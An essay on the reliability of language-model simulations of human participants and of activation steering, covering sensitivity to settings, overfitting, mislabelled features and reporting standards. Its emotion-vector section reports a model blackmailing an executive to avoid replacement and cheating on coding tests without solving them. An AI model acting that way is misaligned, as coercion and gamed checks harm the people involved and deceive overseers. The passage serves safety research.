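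The correlation between the two scales was 0.26 in the human data and ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 in the simulations. The closest match, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1. With the same model, the correlation was −0.18 at a temperature of 1.5 and 0.00 at 0.5.

Some of this mismatch arises because the human sample was small, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.45. When Cummins split the human data in two, one half predicted the other's correlation with a typical error of 0.24, hardly better than the simulations' 0.26. But a researcher who had only simulations could still have reported a strong positive correlation, a negative one or none.

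Cummins also repeated part of a highly cited 2023 study by Argyle and others, which tested whether simulated Americans reproduce the links between attributes such as ideology, church attendance and voting. In the original simulation, the pattern of links correlated at 0.72 with the human pattern. Cummins tried 66 variations, and in the 53 that gave usable results, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. Newer models were not consistently better than older ones.

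Many steering studies use a language model to score text, so the choice of model matters. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science, such as classifying political ideology, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Judged against results from human labels, the most capable models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of the hypotheses and the smallest for about half. Errors were most common, at nearly 70%, when the p-value was close to 0.05. Careful prompting made little difference, as the choice of prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in error risk.

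Even a small set of human labels can protect against false positives. With 100 human labels and no machine ones, the false-positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when the researchers mixed human and machine labels without a statistical correction. The corrections they tested reduced false positives but caused many more real effects to be missed. This is a good reason in a steering study to have people score at least a random sample of the text and to check whether the main result holds in that sample.

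Leaving out the persona can also change which option a simulation favours. In another of Zhu and colleagues' studies, simulated clients read revised versions of a contract. With persona descriptions, acceptance was 17.25 percentage points higher when the company changed both the payment and liability terms than when it changed only the liability terms. Without the descriptions, it was 15.5 points lower. The researchers also assembled the two prompts differently, so the missing personas may not be the only cause. Ren and colleagues' colour labels showed that even an irrelevant detail can change a persona's estimated effect.

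### Fixed settings and held-out tasks

Cummins recommends that researchers decide before generating any data what the simulation is for, which human data they will compare it with and how they will measure success. Cummins also recommends publishing the results for all reasonable settings as a specification curve, a chart that arranges the results from lowest to highest and shows which settings produced each one. For the study with 480 versions, readers could then see how many of them agree.

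Researchers who want a single best setting need to choose it on one part of the human data and test it on another. When Cummins did this with the 85 people, the best setting for the first half matched the human correlation almost exactly (0.169 against 0.165). In the second half, the same setting gave a correlation of −0.02, while the human correlation was 0.357. With the 500 people in the voting study, the best setting's score fell only from 0.877 to 0.804. The larger sample is the most likely reason, though Cummins doesn't rule out others. A steering strength tuned on a few dozen people may therefore fit mostly noise.

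A setting that works well in one study may also work poorly in another. GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5 with full demographic information did best in the voting study but did worse than about three quarters of the settings at reproducing the correlation between the two psychological scales.

Testing a simulation on people whose data wasn't used to tune it isn't enough if every question comes from the same famous experiment. Hullman and colleagues describe a method by Manning and Horton that starts by defining a family of tasks. For example, 10 guaranteed payments, 20 prizes and 5 probabilities give 1,000 different lotteries. The researcher draws 100 at random, collects human choices on all of them, tunes the simulation on 50 and tests it on the other 50. Because the draw is random, the test gives a fair estimate of accuracy across all 1,000 lotteries, even if the model has memorised some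 of them. That estimate may not hold for other kinds of decisions, such as those about pensions or job offers.

Running the study on several models is an easier check. Zhu and colleagues did this with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and the models mostly agreed on the direction of the compared effects but not on their size. This agreement makes it less likely that the direction of an effect is a quirk of one model. But all three are assistants trained on similar text, so their agreement doesn't show that people would behave the same way. A steering study would also need a separate vector for each model.

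### Wrong labels and disappearing services

The readable labels on SAE features make it easy to build a theory on a wrong label. When Llama-3.3-70B listed uses for a brick, the second most active feature in Fan and colleagues' analysis was labelled "The Russian word for brick". When it suggested improvements to a stapler, one of the most active features was about marketing language for writing instruments. Fan and colleagues dismiss the first as a linguistic hint but interpret the second as a possible sign that innovation comes from connecting a product with others that appear in the same context. A simpler explanation is that staplers and pens appear together in office-supply catalogues.

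A researcher can test a label before relying on it. For example, someone who knows only the label could read pairs of passages and guess which passage in each pair activates the feature more. Random guessing would get about 10 of 20 pairs right, and would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. The passages should include some that activate the feature moderately, because a label often fits only the strongest examples. The researcher should still run a steering test.

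Researchers may find it convenient to steer through a company's hosted service instead of running the model themselves, but the company may replace the model, retrain the SAE or change the scale on which users set a feature. A setting such as "feature 4,512 at 0.6" could then have a different effect, and it would be unusable if the service closed. Fan and colleagues' lottery results changed even between two installations of the same Llama model.

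The best protection against a model changing is to use downloadable weights and publish the steering vector, which is only a list of several thousand numbers. If a study has to use a hosted service, running the same reference questions at the beginning and end would reveal a change during the study, but other researchers may still be unable to repeat the study later.

### When a simulation is evidence about people

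Hullman and colleagues distinguish between exploratory and confirmatory uses of simulation. A researcher can use simulations to find confusing instructions or decide which of many designs to try first, because a human study will follow. A good match between simulated and human results in earlier studies isn't enough to support a confirmatory claim about people.

Drawing on work by Ludwig and others, they set out two conditions for simply replacing human answers with simulated ones. The model must not have seen the kind of task in training, and its errors must not distort the quantity the researcher wants to estimate. The first condition is hard to meet for lotteries and ultimatum games, which appear in many textbooks, and the second is harder still. Suppose cautious people really invest 40% of their savings in shares and bold people 50%. A simulation that gives 35% and 55% has an average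 error of zero but doubles the difference between the groups.

This is a particular danger with steering because researchers compare a model steered one way with a model steered the other way. If the vector exaggerates the trait, that error directly biases the estimated effect. High accuracy doesn't prevent this. In a simulation by Egami and others that Hullman and colleagues cite, labels that were 90% accurate produced a regression estimate with a bias of roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

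Statistical calibration deals with this by collecting some human answers and using them to correct the simulated ones. One version, prediction-powered inference, estimates an average as

human mean − w·(simulated mean for the same people − simulated mean for a larger sample)

where the weight w is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose 40% of 200 people take a gamble. The model predicts 55% for those same people and 58% for 5,000 others drawn from the same population. With w = 1, the estimate is 40 − (55 − 58) = 43%. The model overestimates gambling by 15 points, but this cancels out because the formula uses only the difference between the two simulated averages. That difference suggests the 200 people were slightly more cautious than the population. If the model's predictions are useless, w should be close to zero, which leaves the human average.

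Adding simulated data to human data has so far improved precision only modestly. In a study of moral dilemmas, Broska and others added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones, and the result was as precise as one from at most 11,275 human decisions. Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who have collected enough human data to estimate the model's bias may no longer need the simulation.

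Steering is also hard to check against human data, because researchers cannot raise a person's appetite for risk by a set amount, as they can raise λ in a model. The nearest human comparison is between people who already differ in their attitude to risk, but they also differ in age, income and much else. If the steered model and the human data disagree, either could be wrong. Steering is easier to check against experiments that also change something in people, such as giving them a warning that makes them more cautious for a few minutes.

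Human data are most needed when a steered persona might reproduce a stereotype of a social group. In the replication study by Cui and others, the share of main effects that language models reproduced fell from 77% to 42% for socially sensitive topics such as race and gender.

Researchers also need to choose the right comparison. Wang, Chen and Wen (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation*, argue against checking whether a model gives the one answer that a person gave, since the same person might answer differently on another day. Suppose someone would choose three options 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. A model that always picks the first option will match that person's recorded answer half the time. The most likely answer of a model that reproduces all three percentages will match just as often, so accuracy can't distinguish the two models. The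 total variation distance between the model's percentages and the person's can distinguish them, since it is 0.5 for the first model and 0 for the second.

A researcher who tunes steering strength for accuracy could therefore end up with simulated participants who never vary. To compare whole distributions, Wang and colleagues had 193 people divide probability among the possible answers to 100 questions. These probabilities are people's own estimates of how they would answer, which may differ from how they actually would. Most surveys record only one answer per person, so for these the researchers pool similar people's answers to the same question. Training Qwen3-8B on the pooled answers instead of single ones reduced its average total variation distance from the human distributions by 31%.

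### Emotion vectors and harmful conduct

Steering an emotion can change behavior that seems largely unrelated to it. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial Anthropic model. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics about characters who felt that emotion. To build the emotion's vector, they averaged the model's activations over those stories and subtracted the average across emotions. They then removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text.

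The vectors changed the model's preferences. The researchers had it choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if two activities had been evenly matched, the model would then choose the steered one about 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector and 15% with the "hostile" one. A simulated shopper's choice could shift in the same way if a researcher steered the model while it read only one of two product descriptions.

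Steering with emotion vectors also changed how often the model behaved harmfully in tests. In one test, the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the emails that the company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the research, reports that an early, unreleased version of the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs without steering. The "desperate" vector raised this rate and the "calm" vector lowered it, so the changes are unlikely to be the result of steering simply disrupting the model. The released model rarely behaves this way. A moderate amount of "anger" also made blackmail more common, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage.

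The "desperate" vector also increased cheating on programming tasks that had no honest solution: the model wrote code that passed the tests without doing what the task required. In some of these runs, the text still read as calm and methodical. Reading transcripts is therefore not a reliable way to detect a vector's effects, and a study also needs to measure the model's behavior.

An economist might use such a vector to simulate a tenant facing eviction. If the study is about how financial pressure affects borrowing, the economist needs to know whether the simulated tenant has also become more willing to lie on a loan application, even though that change may be realistic, since some desperate people do cheat.

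Steering can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when that is not the aim. Before people talk to a steered chatbot, researchers should repeat its safety tests with the vector switched on, at every strength the trial will use. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on Sonnet 4.5 because its weights are not public and the blackmail test used a version that Anthropic never released.

### Deliberate misuse

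A dishonest researcher could exploit the same flexibility that misleads an honest one. Someone choosing among the models and prompts that Baumann and colleagues tested could produce a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect, hide 98.1% of the true effects and reverse the direction of 68.3%. The study shows how easy such manipulation is when models label text, but not that anyone has done it. It did not include steering, which would also let a researcher choose among layers and strengths.

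Baumann and colleagues warn that a manipulated analysis is almost impossible to distinguish from a legitimate one afterwards. They recommend registering the settings in advance, but this offers less protection than in human research. People are expensive to recruit, so few researchers can run a study 480 times before registering it. With a simulation, a researcher could do that over a weekend and then register the version that gave the desired result. Registering the whole range of settings and reporting every result would be safer, as would having another team choose the settings. Predicting human data that nobody has collected yet is better still, because the researcher can't tune the simulation to fit the data.

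A researcher could also present simulated answers as human ones, and paid survey participants could have a model answer for them. Hullman and colleagues mention an automated survey respondent that Westwood built in 2025 as an adversarial test, which shows that such deception is technically possible but is not a case of fraud. Cummins notes that Toluna, Ipsos and Qualtrics openly sell synthetic participants or panels to supplement or replace human respondents. People citing a figure from such a panel could omit that it was simulated without intending to deceive.

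Statistical tests may catch crude fabrication, because simulated answers usually vary too little, but these tests will become less useful as simulations improve. Journals could ask for records of recruitment, consent and payment, which are harder to fake than a spreadsheet of answers. Researchers could also mark which answers in the data file are simulated.

The third kind of misuse concerns AI systems that people talk to. Kirk and colleagues measured how attachment changes with steering strength to understand the risk, but a company could use the same procedure to find the setting that makes its companion app hardest to leave. It is well documented that one vector can increase attachment, but the idea that a company has chosen a steering strength for this purpose is so far only a fear. There is even less direct evidence for the fear that someone will tune a vector to make a chatbot as persuasive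 as possible.

A rule against steering would do little to prevent this, because companies can also make a chatbot warmer with prompts or training. Looking at outcomes would make more sense. Besides time spent in the app, a company that tests several versions of a companion could measure loneliness, reliance and distress at losing access, and let outside researchers examine the results. Since warmth brought no detectable health benefit in Kirk and colleagues' trial, a company would struggle to defend the setting that creates the most attachment as good for users.

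### What a steering study should report

Most of these checks depend on other researchers being able to see how the study was done. The table lists what they would need to repeat it.

| Part of the study | What to report |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, software and temperature, and whether the researchers or a company ran it |
| Vector | The vector itself, the texts or choices behind it, and the layers and tokens steered |
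| Strength | The unit, every value tried and the reason for the final choice |
| Task | Full prompts, the order of the options and all alternative wordings |
| Runs | The number planned and completed, with refusals and unusable answers |
| Scoring | The judge and its instructions, with human scores for a sample |
| Comparisons | Random directions, the best prompt found, unrelated traits and human data |

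Leaving out unusable answers can change a result. In Cummins's voting study, the number of simulated people with complete answers ranged from 0 to 500 out of 500, depending on the settings, partly because some models refused to guess a person's race, gender or age. A strongly steered model may also produce unreadable text. If it does so mostly on difficult questions, dropping those answers will make the model look more coherent than it was.

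Zhu and colleagues' system records every trial, including the persona, the material the model saw and its response, and reports failed or missing trials. Steering studies could add the steering vector and its strength to each record. Another researcher could then rescore the same answers with a different judge without running the model again.
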